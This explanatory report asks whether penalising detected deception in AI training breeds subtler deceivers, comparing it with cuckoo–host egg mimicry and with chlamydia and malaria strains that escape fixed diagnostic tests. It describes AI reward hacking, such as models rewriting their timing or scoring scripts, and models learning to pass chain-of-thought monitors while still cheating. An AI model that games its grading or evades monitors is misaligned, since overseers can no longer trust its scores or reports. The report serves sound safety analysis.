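# Does Penalising Detected Deception Breed Subtler Deceivers? Biological Arms Races and AI Training Compared

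## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

AI developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs, and they give low scores to outputs in which they catch the model deceiving someone. A bird that throws a badly matched cuckoo egg out of its nest also penalises the deception it detects, and over many generations some cuckoos have evolved eggs that match better. Several AI researchers take this resemblance as a warning that developers who keep penalising detected deception may end up with models whose deception they can't see. How seriously to take the warning depends on how far training a model works like evolution.

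A hypothetical developer is training a model to make programs run faster. A script times each program, and the model's score depends on the time. An engineer reads some transcripts and finds that the model has rewritten the timing script and left the program unchanged. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on why automated cheating detectors are hard to evaluate, cites real examples from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which agents tampered with the Python functions that scored them and could report afterwards that this went against the specification. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. The developer then has another model read every transcript and flag tampering, deducts points for whatever it flags, and trains the first model again. Flags fall from 120 per thousand transcripts to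 5.

The developer can conclude that the model now produces much less of what the monitor flags. How much cheating remains is a different matter. Suppose that the monitor originally caught 80% of cheats (this share is its detection rate), so that 120 flags stood for 150 cheats. If it still catches 80%, then 5 flags stand for about 6 cheats. But the developer measured that 80% on the old cheats, and the retrained model may produce new ones. If the monitor catches only 5% of those, the same 5 flags stand for 100 cheats. (The sum leaves out false alarms, honest transcripts that the monitor wrongly flags.)

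Rerunning the same monitor won't distinguish these cases. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out, once a developer has trained against a measure, we should expect good results on it both from a well-behaved model and from a badly behaved one that has learned to pass. The developer needs a held-out detector, one that never influenced the training. Even that helps only to the extent that it catches deception the first monitor misses.

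### Deceivers, detectors and arms races

"Deception" usually implies intent, and a cuckoo's egg has none. Researchers who study animal signals therefore define deception by its effects, and *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey of the field, applies that definition to AI. It calls a signal deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts sensibly on that belief, and thereby benefits the sender. Similarly, a deceiver in this report is an organism or model whose signals or outputs lead another party to a false belief that benefits the deceiver or earns it reward. The other party can be as simple as a program that records the wrong time, as it was for the model that rewrote the timing script.

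Mistakes don't count as deception, which makes labelling difficult because the same wrong answer can be a deception from one model and a mistake from another. Chen and colleagues look for a pattern that recurs in similar contexts, becomes more likely as its reward increases, and changes what the receiver does.

A detector is anything that separates deceptive from honest cases, such as a host bird's eye, a laboratory test or a monitoring model. A detector for a language model can examine the model's final output, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as lying, from the activations.

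In biology, an arms race requires both sides to change. *Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) describes how an adaptation in one lineage, such as predators, can change the selection pressure on another, such as their prey, and so give rise to a counter-adaptation. If this happens reciprocally, it may lead to the runaway escalation called an arms race. When a deceiver changes in response to a detector that stays fixed, the process is one-sided selection. The developer's retraining was one-sided because the monitor stayed the same. If the developer now finds the new cheats and builds a better monitor, and this leads to newer cheats, the exchange starts to look like an arms race.

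### How selection changes a population, and how RL changes a policy

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes what is probably the most cited summary of natural selection, written by the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970. In this summary, individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses wolves as an example. A long-legged wolf catches prey that a shorter-legged one would narrowly miss, so more copies of the genes for long legs reach the next generation. Average leg length increases although no wolf's legs have grown, and the cycle repeats.

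Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by making its higher-scoring outputs more likely and its lower-scoring outputs less likely. It adjusts the model's policy, which is its current tendency to produce each possible output. In each step of GRPO, a common RL method for language models, the training program draws a batch of prompts and has the model write several answers to each. It scores every answer, then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

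Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how close the two processes are on paper. They treat each pair of prompt and answer as a member of a population, and a training step as a change in how frequent each member is. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an answer, *T* its average over all answers, and ω an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

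ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

which is the Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary biology. The covariance is the selection part: a trait spreads if the answers that carry it tend to be the ones that training makes likelier. The other term covers changes in the trait score of one and the same answer. For anything visible in the text it is zero, since a given text either contains a trick or doesn't. For a trait measured in activations it need not be zero, because an updated model can process the same text with different internal numbers.

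The equation doesn't require the reward to target the trait. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the model learned to defer to it as a by-product and followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The team also ran a toy policy with 16 possible actions per prompt, in which a trait that no action displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

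### The argument from biology

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Deceptive behaviour varies in how detectable it is.
2. The penalty falls on detection and not on deception as such.
3. Less detectable variants therefore do better than more detectable ones.
4. The process repeats.
5. So deceivers grow subtler.

Versions of this argument have circulated for some years. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) drew the parallel with biology directly, citing a pit viper that passes for a vine, and suggested that selection might favour deceptive AIs in the same way, without malice. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices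 in AI Systems*, compares models that behave differently under evaluation to camouflaged prey, which needn't know that it is hiding. Ferrara offers this only as a structural analogy and leaves to future work how it would happen inside a particular model.

The premise about variation is easy to accept for birds' eggs. For a model, the relevant variation is among the answers it writes during training. If it never produces a cheat that the monitor misses, training can't reinforce one. The toy policy, which lacks the trait entirely, is the extreme case. How often a model finds such a cheat presumably depends on how capable it is and how many kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

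Developers can probably penalise only what they detect as deception, which may differ slightly or greatly from the deception that actually occurs. Yudkowsky's sentence leaves open how much of the resulting pressure is towards honest thoughts and how much is towards hidden ones.

The step to "do better" needs the most care, because subtle cheats compete with honest work as well as with crude cheats. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are honest attempts at a hard task and earn 0.4 on average, 30% are crude cheats and 10% are subtle ones, and every cheat earns 1. The average score is 0.64, so honest attempts become less common. If a monitor then cuts the score of crude cheats to 0, the average drops to 0.34. Honest attempts now score slightly above average and begin to spread, but subtle cheats score far above it and spread much faster. If subtle cheats are hard to pull off and earn only 0.3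 on average, honest attempts spread faster than subtle cheats.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) contains a model in which getting better at the task doesn't eliminate cheating. An AI's fitness in this model is the sum of its real capability and its skill at manipulating evaluators, and selection pushes both to their maximum. The result assumes that the two are independent, so that an AI can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. The model doesn't apply where deception takes effort that could have gone into the task. The paper also suggests that replacing human judgement with objective criteria could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though reward hacking would remain.

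Dawkins and Krebs did not think the repetition in an arms race has to go on for ever. One side may drive the other extinct, one may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own, both may settle at a local optimum, or the race may cycle. Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that attempts to reduce deception act as selection pressure for more covert deception and create a "co-evolutionary arms race". That goes beyond the five steps above, which need only one-sided selection, because a race also requires detectors that change in response.

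### Two readings of "subtler"

The conclusion that deceivers grow subtler can mean two things, and they differ a good deal in how worrying they are.

On the *leftover reading*, the deception that remains is subtler on average. In the earlier example, the developer's model cheated 150 times per thousand transcripts, and the monitor flagged 120 of those cheats and missed 30. If, after retraining, the monitor flags 5 and still misses 30, subtle cheats rise from a fifth of all cheating to six-sevenths, though there are no more of them than before. The typical remaining cheat is much harder to catch because 115 of the crude ones are gone.

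On the *growth reading*, subtle deception becomes more common than it would have been without the penalty. Suppose that after training with the penalty, the monitor flags 5 cheats and misses 95. The penalty may have converted some crude cheats into subtle ones, but a before-and-after comparison can't settle this, because missed cheats might have risen to 95 without the penalty as the model got better at everything. The growth reading could also be true when missed cheats fall, for example from 30 to 20 with the penalty when they would have fallen to 10 without it. Testing it therefore requires a second run that starts from the same point and differs only in having no penalty.

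A policy's probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability crude cheats lose, other answers gain. If nearly all of it goes to honest work, only the leftover reading holds, but if a good part goes to subtle cheats, the growth reading holds too. Because one set of parameters produces every answer, penalising crude cheats might also make subtle ones rarer. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, rewarding correct sums similarly affected another behaviour, making deference to hints more common. Yudkowsky's sentence and the survey's talk of an arms race are both claims about growth, but finding that the surviving deception is hard to spot supports only the leftover reading.

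### Three time scales

Penalties can act repeatedly on three time scales. The shortest is *within one training run*, where each of a great many steps nudges the parameters away from whatever the monitor just flagged. If a small change in the model is enough to get past the monitor, this process is the most likely to produce it.

In *repeated runs*, the developer trains a model, tests it, dislikes the result, changes something and trains again. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this pressure works differently from training against the test. In his toy case, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend), and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of a hundred models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones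 pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another idea therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time. Now suppose the test is easy to get around, so that every misaligned model that fails is close to another misaligned one that passes. A developer who builds this test into training as a penalty probably gets an aligned model only about 10% of the time, because training moves each failing model to its passing neighbour.

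The 50% follows arithmetically from the set-up, but the 10% is MacDermott's guess about the effect of training. He concedes that if 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass the test, discarding the models that fail raises the developer's chance of an aligned model to just 2%. A commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Real developers also choose their next idea by looking at which earlier ones scored well, which brings back some of the pressure that training against the test would create. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise distinguishes iterating against a detector from training against it, and predicts that either will be more useful the more robust the detector is.

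The longest scale spans *successive models*. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats successive versions of an agent as generations of a lineage, in which copies inherit a way of trading off objectives. Training recipes, sets of tests and text can all pass from one model to the next. Ferrara points out that the material models learn from already contains a lot about evaluation, deception and monitoring, and that the field keeps adjusting its models to do well on the same published benchmarks. Pressure on this scale can build up without anyone planning it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the oversight signal in training. The same had happened with the earlier Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had unclear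 priorities about whether to avoid it.

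## Cuckoos and their hosts, where both sides evolve

The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, which incubate them and feed the chicks. Biologists call a bird that breeds this way a brood parasite, and the birds that raise its young its hosts. The cuckoo is the deceiver, and the host's eyesight and its rule for throwing eggs out together form the detector. Hosts that raise cuckoos leave fewer offspring of their own, so the detector evolves without anyone designing or updating it. Because both sides can evolve, a full arms race is possible.

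### From costly parasitism to matching eggs

The arms race starts with the harm cuckoos do to their hosts. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution in Action*, studied ashy-throated parrotbills, small songbirds of south-western China. Cuckoos had laid in 24 of the 555 nests the team recorded (4.3%). Whenever the parrotbills accepted the cuckoo's egg, they lost their whole brood, because the cuckoo chick pushed every other egg out of the nest. A parrotbill that recognised and removed the foreign egg in time would save most of its clutch.

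To find out whether hosts do this, researchers add eggs to their nests. *The past, present and future of ‘cuckoos versus reed warblers’* credits Davies and Brooke's 1988 experiments at Wicken Fen, in England, with opening a new era in this research. Researchers usually vary how closely the added egg matches the host's own and record whether the host keeps it. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* gives results for two European hosts. Reed warblers rejected 3.6% of eggs taken from other reed warblers' nests, but 61.8% of eggs painted plain brown or blue. Great reed warblers rejected 13.6% and 92.9% respectively. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025) used three levels of resemblance in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*. The warblers accepted every egg from their own species and rejected 67–83% of poor imitations, depending on the stage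 of breeding, and 87–100% of eggs that didn't resemble theirs at all.

Rejection favours cuckoos whose eggs match the host's more closely. Individual female cuckoos tend to favour one host species and lay one distinctive type of egg, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports at least fifteen types in Europe. If rejection drives the matching, the best matches should occur with the hosts that reject the most foreign eggs. Brooke and Davies reported this pattern in *Nature* in 1988, according to a summary by Ayala in *Articles Alert*. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) report in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* that hosts of the best-matching cuckoo races reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of the poorer matchers reject 0–40%.

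The parrotbills show the same relationship within a single population. Each female lays plain white eggs, plain blue eggs or, rarely, pale blue ones, and the local cuckoos lay the same three colours. Yang and colleagues swapped one egg in each test nest for a real parrotbill egg or a painted plaster model, and graded its contrast with the host's own eggs from 1 (a match) to 5. Across all their trials combined, hosts accepted 8% of eggs at grade 5, 13% at grade 4, 21% at grade 3, 38% at grade 2 and 81% at grade 1. Each step towards a match raised an egg's chance of being accepted, and the last step raised it most, so mimicry could evolve gradually here.

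The team also found 24 eggs laid by cuckoos, 19 of them in nests with eggs of the same colour. Parrotbills rejected all 4 mismatched eggs whose fate the team could follow, but only 2 of 14 matched ones. Yang and colleagues warn that parrotbills may have removed other mismatched eggs before anyone saw them. Removal alone could make matches look this common, even if cuckoos laid without regard to colour. That would be a natural example of the leftover reading of "subtler". Removal doesn't explain why the cuckoos lay white and blue eggs at all, however, and evolution in response to the host is the likelier explanation for that.

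### Finer rejection and more varied eggs

Once a parasite's eggs match its host's, the host can evolve finer discrimination. It can also evolve eggs that vary more from one female to the next, so that no parasite's egg matches them all. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared these defences in three Zambian warblers that the cuckoo finch parasitises now or probably did in the past. They measured ten features of the eggs' colour, brightness and pattern, adjusted for what birds can see. The tawny-flanked prinia had the most varied eggs and the crudest discrimination. The red-faced cisticola had the least varied eggs and rejected eggs on the smallest differences. The rattling cisticola was in between on both counts. In simulations where cuckoo finches laid at random, the two strategies protected hosts about equally well.

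Variety among a host species' eggs can defeat even a near-perfect mimic. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied the African cuckoo and its host, the fork-tailed drongo. The two species' eggs are so alike that a statistical classifier assigned only about two-thirds of them to the right species. A drongo has an easier task than the classifier because she lays the same type of egg all her life and needs only to notice one that differs from hers. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and from plain to blotched, so a cuckoo egg that closely resembles some females' eggs may still look different from hers.

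The team replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, often choosing a close match, and the hosts still rejected 76. From these trials the team estimated how the chance of rejection rises with the difference in pattern. They then paired real cuckoo and drongo eggs at random a thousand times, and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. If every bird laid its species' average egg, the figure would drop to 35.9%. These percentages are rough because the team had only 28 cuckoo eggs to sample from, but the gap between them is large. At the 93.7% rejection rate, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 of them accepted and, after losses to nest predators, would raise about one chick every four years.

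How subtle a deception is depends on what the detector compares it with. African cuckoo eggs are very hard to tell from drongo eggs in general, but they usually differ noticeably from the eggs of a particular drongo.

### When a host should throw an egg out

A host that rejects eggs will sometimes reject its own. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes this problem in reed warblers, whose eggs vary within a single clutch. A stricter rule for rejecting eggs makes a warbler less likely to accept a cuckoo's egg but more likely to reject its own. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of distinguishing two overlapping kinds of case, gives the best threshold for rejection.

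Suppose a host examines the oddest egg in its nest. Let *p* be the probability that this egg is foreign, before the host takes its appearance into account. If a cuckoo has laid in the nest, assume that its egg is the oddest one, so that *p* is simply the share of nests with a cuckoo egg. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a foreign egg would look like this, divided by the probability that the host's own oddest egg would. Keeping the egg is a mistake if it is foreign, and rejecting it is a mistake if it isn't. Weighting each mistake by its probability and its cost, the host does better to reject when

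likelihood ratio (foreign to own) > (1 − *p*) · C(false rejection) / [*p* · C(acceptance)]

Suppose a host loses 1 egg when it wrongly rejects one of its own, and 4 young when it accepts a cuckoo egg. If cuckoos lay in 5% of nests, the host should reject an egg only if its appearance is at least (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 4) = 4.75 times as likely for a cuckoo egg as for one of its own. At 25% parasitism, this threshold falls to (0.75 × 1) / (0.25 × 4) = 0.75, so the host should reject even some eggs that look slightly more like its own than like a cuckoo's.

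What this does to rejection rates depends on how good the mimicry is. As an illustration, suppose that the host scores the oddest egg by how far it departs from the rest of the clutch. Scores for own eggs and for foreign eggs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of the two curves are 2 apart for a moderate mimic and 1 apart for a close one. A host that uses the best threshold then gets these results:

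| Mimicry | Nests with a cuckoo egg | Cuckoo eggs rejected | Other nests that lose an egg by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5% | 59% | 4% |
| Moderate | 25% | 87% | 20% |
| Close | 5% | 15% | 2% |
| Close | 25% | 78% | 42% |

When mimicry is close and cuckoos are few, the host's best available rule accepts 85% of cuckoo eggs. Its eyesight is the same in every row. The host accepts so many because with a stricter rule it would lose more in its own eggs than it saved in young.

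The table also shows frequency dependence, where a strategy's payoff changes with how common it is. A close mimic gets past 85% of hosts while cuckoos are rare, but only 22% once they are common and hosts have adjusted. Successful deception therefore tends to become less effective as it spreads. Conversely, when deceivers become scarce, a strict detector mostly harms its owner.

Real hosts do relax their defences. Reed warblers' defences weakened as cuckoos became rarer, as Rose Thorogood and Nicholas Davies documented in *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline* (2013). This kind of change doesn't require genetic change. Great reed warblers that have seen an adult cuckoo near the nest, or a badly matching egg in it, then reject more of the moderately good mimics, according to *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*. In the formula,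 the sighting raises *p* for that nest.

### What the race needs

Persistent selection can lead to an arms race only if the relevant traits vary genetically, as Queller and Strassmann (2018) point out in *Evolutionary Conflict*. Cuckoo egg type probably passes from mother to daughter, while the relevant traits in hosts depend on both inheritance and learning.

The effect of learning on the arms race is unclear. If a bird can learn to spot foreign eggs, selection for inborn discrimination might weaken. Xu and colleagues studied this with an experiment and a model. In the experiment, they gave American robins an artificial egg that resembled either a robin's egg or that of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite. The robins rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. A day later, the researchers removed any of these eggs that remained and gave every nest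 a deep blue egg, a type that robins reject about half the time. Receiving a cowbird-like egg first made robins more likely to reject the blue one. Those robins rejected 18 of 23 blue eggs, while robins that had received a robin-like egg rejected 9 of 20.

In the model, a host that discards an egg from its first clutch becomes stricter with its second. Over many generations, moderate learning also made hosts' inborn thresholds stricter and, as long as parasites were not too common, led to parasite eggs that matched better. Learning therefore sped up the arms race rather than substituting for evolution. When learning was very strong, the parasite's eggs evolved to be smaller than the host's, so hosts, which in the model always suspected the largest egg, threw out more of their own. The inborn threshold then became more lenient again. The researchers doubt that this would happen with egg size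 in nature, since a real host would probably start to suspect unusually small eggs too.

The race also needs time. The common cuckoo's present host races are fairly recent, whereas the cuckoo finch split from its closest relatives about 20 million years ago. Spottiswoode and Stevens suggest that this may be why eggs differ much more from female to female in hosts of the cuckoo finch, and of some other African and Asian parasites, than in hosts of the common cuckoo. The conflict must also keep doing harm, because defences have drawbacks of their own and can be lost when the threat is absent. Queller and Strassmann give the example of birds on Guam, which had lost their defences in the absence of predators and were wiped out when people introduced the brown tree snake.

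### Which side selection pushes harder

Even when all these conditions hold, one side may be under much stronger selection than the other. Dawkins and Krebs proposed the *life–dinner principle* in their 1979 paper on arms races. A rabbit that loses a chase with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses a dinner. Other things being equal, selection should therefore be stronger on the rabbit, and prey should stay ahead. Dawkins later described a *rare-enemy principle* that has the opposite effect. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits rarely or never meet one, so better defences do little for the average rabbit.

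McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. They treated lifespan as fitness and asked how much an animal gains, relative to others of its species, from a small improvement in its chances per attack. Selection turns out to be stronger on the prey only if

*b* < (*ak*)² · (predators / prey) · (*m*_pred / *m*_prey)

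Here *a* is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, *k* is the share that succeed, and the two *m*'s are the death rates from all other causes. A predator's death rate from hunger is *b* / (*ak*), so *b* measures how badly failed hunts affect it. If each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of the attacks succeed, and death rates from other causes are equal, then with as many predators as prey, the life–dinner principle holds for any *b* below 0.25. With ten prey to each predator, *b* has to be below 0.025. Since prey usually outnumber predators, often by a lot, the principle can easily fail more often than it holds.

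A further model by the same team let running speeds evolve in both predators and prey. When prey only slightly outnumbered predators, they tended to stay ahead and most attacks failed. When prey far outnumbered predators, the predators were ahead. Often the share of attacks that succeeded settled at an intermediate value while both species kept getting faster. Selection also weakened on both species once one was far ahead, because a slightly faster rabbit gains nothing if every fox can still catch it. The model leaves out any disadvantages of being faster, which in nature would eventually limit speed.

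The two principles conflict in the same way for cuckoos and their hosts. The host has more to lose in a single encounter, because it risks a whole brood while the cuckoo risks only one egg among many. But every cuckoo egg has to get past a host, while more than 95% of the parrotbill nests contained no cuckoo egg. So selection for a better match acts on every cuckoo in every generation, while selection for better detection acts on only a small minority of hosts. McLean and colleagues expect relative numbers to matter for parasitism and mimicry too, although they modelled only predators and prey.

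### Hosts that accept, parasites that don't match

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Holleley, Grieve and colleagues (2022), in *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*, describe Australian birds that build domed nests and rarely eject even plastic eggs unlike their own, probably because the nests are too dark to see them well. Biologists have two general explanations for acceptance. The *lag hypothesis* is that the host would benefit from rejecting but hasn't evolved the ability yet. The *equilibrium hypothesis* is that acceptance is already the best policy, given the risk of mistakes. The third row of the table above is such an equilibrium. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* applies the same idea to populations in which some birds accept and others reject.

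Hosts that accept a cuckoo's egg may still reject the chick. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed this for superb fairy-wrens, which build domed nests, in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young* (2003). Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which specialises in fairy-wrens, easily got its eggs past them. But the fairy-wrens later abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's chick, and every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses them only occasionally. They never deserted their own broods. Australian bronze-cuckoo chicks have in turn evolved skin colours and begging calls that resemble those of their hosts' chicks. When detection fails at one stage, selection can thus shift to another, and Feeney (2014) finds evidence of defences and counter-defences from nest building through to the fledgling stage.

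Some parasites have not evolved closely matching eggs even when a host rejects foreign ones. The Asian koel is a cuckoo that uses at least 16 host species, and people had long described its eggs as mimicking those of the house crow. Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels*, measured eggs from the nests of three hosts in Bangladesh. In an earlier test with blue and brown model eggs, common mynas had rejected none, house crows 9.1% and long-tailed shrikes 75%. If rejection were enough to produce mimicry, koel eggs in shrike nests should have matched best, but they were larger than those in the other hosts' nests, although shrikes lay the smallest eggs of the three. Koels laid in 55.6% of the shrike nests, the highest rate among these hosts.

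The shrike is the koel's most recent known host in the area, so koel eggs may not have had time to evolve a match. A parasite that uses several hosts also gains less from matching any one of them, unless each female specialises in one host, and nobody knows whether female koels do. The team had no colour measurements for koel eggs from crow nests, so the oldest claim of mimicry remains only partly tested.

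The koel shows that human eyes can misjudge mimicry. Nahid and colleagues cite errors in both directions. Instruments revealed that the pallid cuckoo's eggs match its hosts' in ways people can't see, and that the great spotted cuckoo's eggs don't match magpie eggs, although people had thought they did. People can also mistake a trait for a counter-adaptation. Holleley and colleagues found relatively thicker eggshells among cuckoos whose hosts mostly accept eggs, so the thickness probably isn't a response to the many hosts that remove eggs by puncturing them. Those cuckoos seem to drop their eggs into the nest from the entrance, so thicker shells may just prevent breakage.

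### Escalation and fluctuation

Biologists use the term "Red Queen dynamics" for continual evolution between enemies, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, distinguish several modes. In the *escalatory* mode, the outcome depends on which side's trait is stronger, such as a newt's toxin or a snake's resistance to it, and selection strengthens both. In the *fluctuating* mode, the outcome depends on whether the two sides match. Parasites that match the most common hosts do well, so those hosts become rarer and the advantage passes to other types. In the *chase* mode, the victim keeps evolving new forms and the exploiter evolves in response.

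Only escalation fits the usual picture of deceivers becoming ever subtler. A blue cuckoo egg is no subtler than a white one. It succeeds in nests where the host's eggs are blue and fails where they are white, so its success depends on how common each kind of nest is.

Liang, Yang and Takasu (2017), in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia*, modelled a cuckoo and its host, an Asian songbird that lays white or blue eggs, with or without spots. In their main example, the cuckoo lays in 5% of nests, and hosts accept 80% of matching eggs, 10% of those that differ in colour or spots alone, and 1% of those that differ in both. When colour and spotting each mutated at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per generation, the frequencies of the four egg types kept oscillating. At 4 in 1,000, they settled at a quarter each. The swings were larger among cuckoos than among hosts because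 every cuckoo egg faces rejection while only 5% of host nests face a cuckoo, the same asymmetry that underlies the rare-enemy principle.

There is little evidence so far of such swings in wild cuckoos. Yang and colleagues recorded more blue parrotbill clutches than white ones in 1999, 42 to 30, but more white ones in each of the five later years they recorded. That would fit an oscillation, but six years of counts are too few to distinguish a cycle from chance or a lasting change.

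Laboratory work has shown more clearly that an arms race can shift from escalation to fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. In a nutrient-rich liquid, bacterial resistance and viral infectivity both escalated for a long time. But resistance also put the bacteria at a disadvantage in other ways, and as these disadvantages accumulated, the bacteria responded less and less to selection for greater resistance. Escalation then gave way to a turnover of types, each resistant to particular viruses, with no further rise in overall resistance. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater disadvantage, the types fluctuated from the start.

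## Pathogens and weeds that slipped past human-made detection

Two infections and a weed suggest that a detection method can select for less detectable targets even if the method itself never changes. A host bird's ability to spot foreign eggs can evolve in response to the cuckoo, but a laboratory test for an infection stays as its manufacturer designed it. A health service may use the same test for years, and the test may become less effective during that time if strains it misses spread.

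The pathogens are not deceivers in the ordinary sense, since a bacterium that merely lacks the DNA that the test targets imitates nothing and sends no false signal. Still, doctor and patient wrongly believe there is no infection, and the bacterium benefits because it goes untreated. The comparison also keeps the main premises of the argument from biology: strains differ in how detectable they are, their descendants inherit the difference, and the penalty (a course of drugs) falls only on infections that the test detects.

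### A chlamydia strain without the tested DNA

*Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, often causes no symptoms, so many infected people find out only from a laboratory test. The usual tests make many copies of a chosen stretch of the bacterium's DNA and detect them. The plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome, is a convenient target because each bacterium carries four to eight copies of it.

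In 2006, the number of chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Halland unexpectedly fell by a quarter. Steensels, Vankeerberghen and De Beenhouwer (2013), in *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology*, describe how two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, checked specimens with a second test, which detects a gene on the chromosome, and found that 13% of the samples were positive on that test alone. These samples contained a strain whose plasmid had lost 377 base pairs (letters of DNA), including the targets of two widely used tests made by Abbott and Roche. Part of the fall in cases was therefore due to missed detections, which could also explain why the developer's flags dropped from 120 to 5.

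A third common test, made by Becton Dickinson (BD), detects a different stretch of the same plasmid and still found the strain. Swedish counties used different tests, so Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) could compare counties in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*. National records for the first half of 2004 show that 7.8% of tests were positive in counties that used Abbott or Roche and 7.9% in counties that used BD. Two years later the figures were 6.7% and 7.8%. The team then examined samples from 12 counties with methods that detect both the new strain and the ordinary ones. The new strain accounted for 20–64% of chlamydia cases in the eight counties with Abbott or Roche tests, and for 7–19% in the counties with BD tests.

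The counties were not assigned their tests at random. If the strain started in a county that used Abbott or Roche, it might have been most common in that area whichever test was used. Herrmann and colleagues suspected that it had been present longest in Dalarna, where its share was 64%. That could explain Dalarna's high figure, but it explains less well why all eight counties with the affected tests had higher shares than every county with BD. People also have partners in other counties, which would spread the strain to places where the test could detect it and reduce the difference between the two groups.

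The team wondered whether the strain had some further advantage. The family of strains to which it belongs usually causes about 40% of chlamydia infections among heterosexuals, so 64% for one member seemed high even after two or more years of missed diagnoses. *Decline of the new Swedish variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (Persson, Hammas and colleagues, 2012) tracked the strain once laboratories could detect it, in an area of 1.1 million people where one laboratory did all the testing. Between 2007 and 2011 the laboratory tested 410,973 patients and found 25,723 infections. The new strain's share of these fell from 30% to 6%, while the number of ordinary infections hardly changed.

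This makes it unlikely that the strain also had a large advantage unrelated to testing, which should have let it keep or increase its share after the change. The deletion may have a small disadvantage that missed diagnoses had outweighed, or the strain may have built up more infections than it could sustain once doctors began to treat it. In either case, its earlier share depended on the laboratories missing it.

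### Malaria parasites that rapid tests miss

*Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths, releases histidine-rich protein 2 (HRP2) into the blood. Most rapid tests for falciparum malaria in Africa detect this protein in a drop of blood from the finger, so health workers can use them in places without a microscope. Under a policy the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2010, health workers test people with suspected malaria and treat those who test positive.

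A parasite that lacks the *hrp2* gene doesn't make the protein HRP2. If the rapid test is the only one available, the infected person may go untreated, which gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the parasite and carry it to someone else. Test-and-treat therefore selects for parasites without the gene. A closely related gene, *hrp3*, makes a similar protein that can also turn many of the tests positive, so parasites that lack both genes are the most likely to escape detection.

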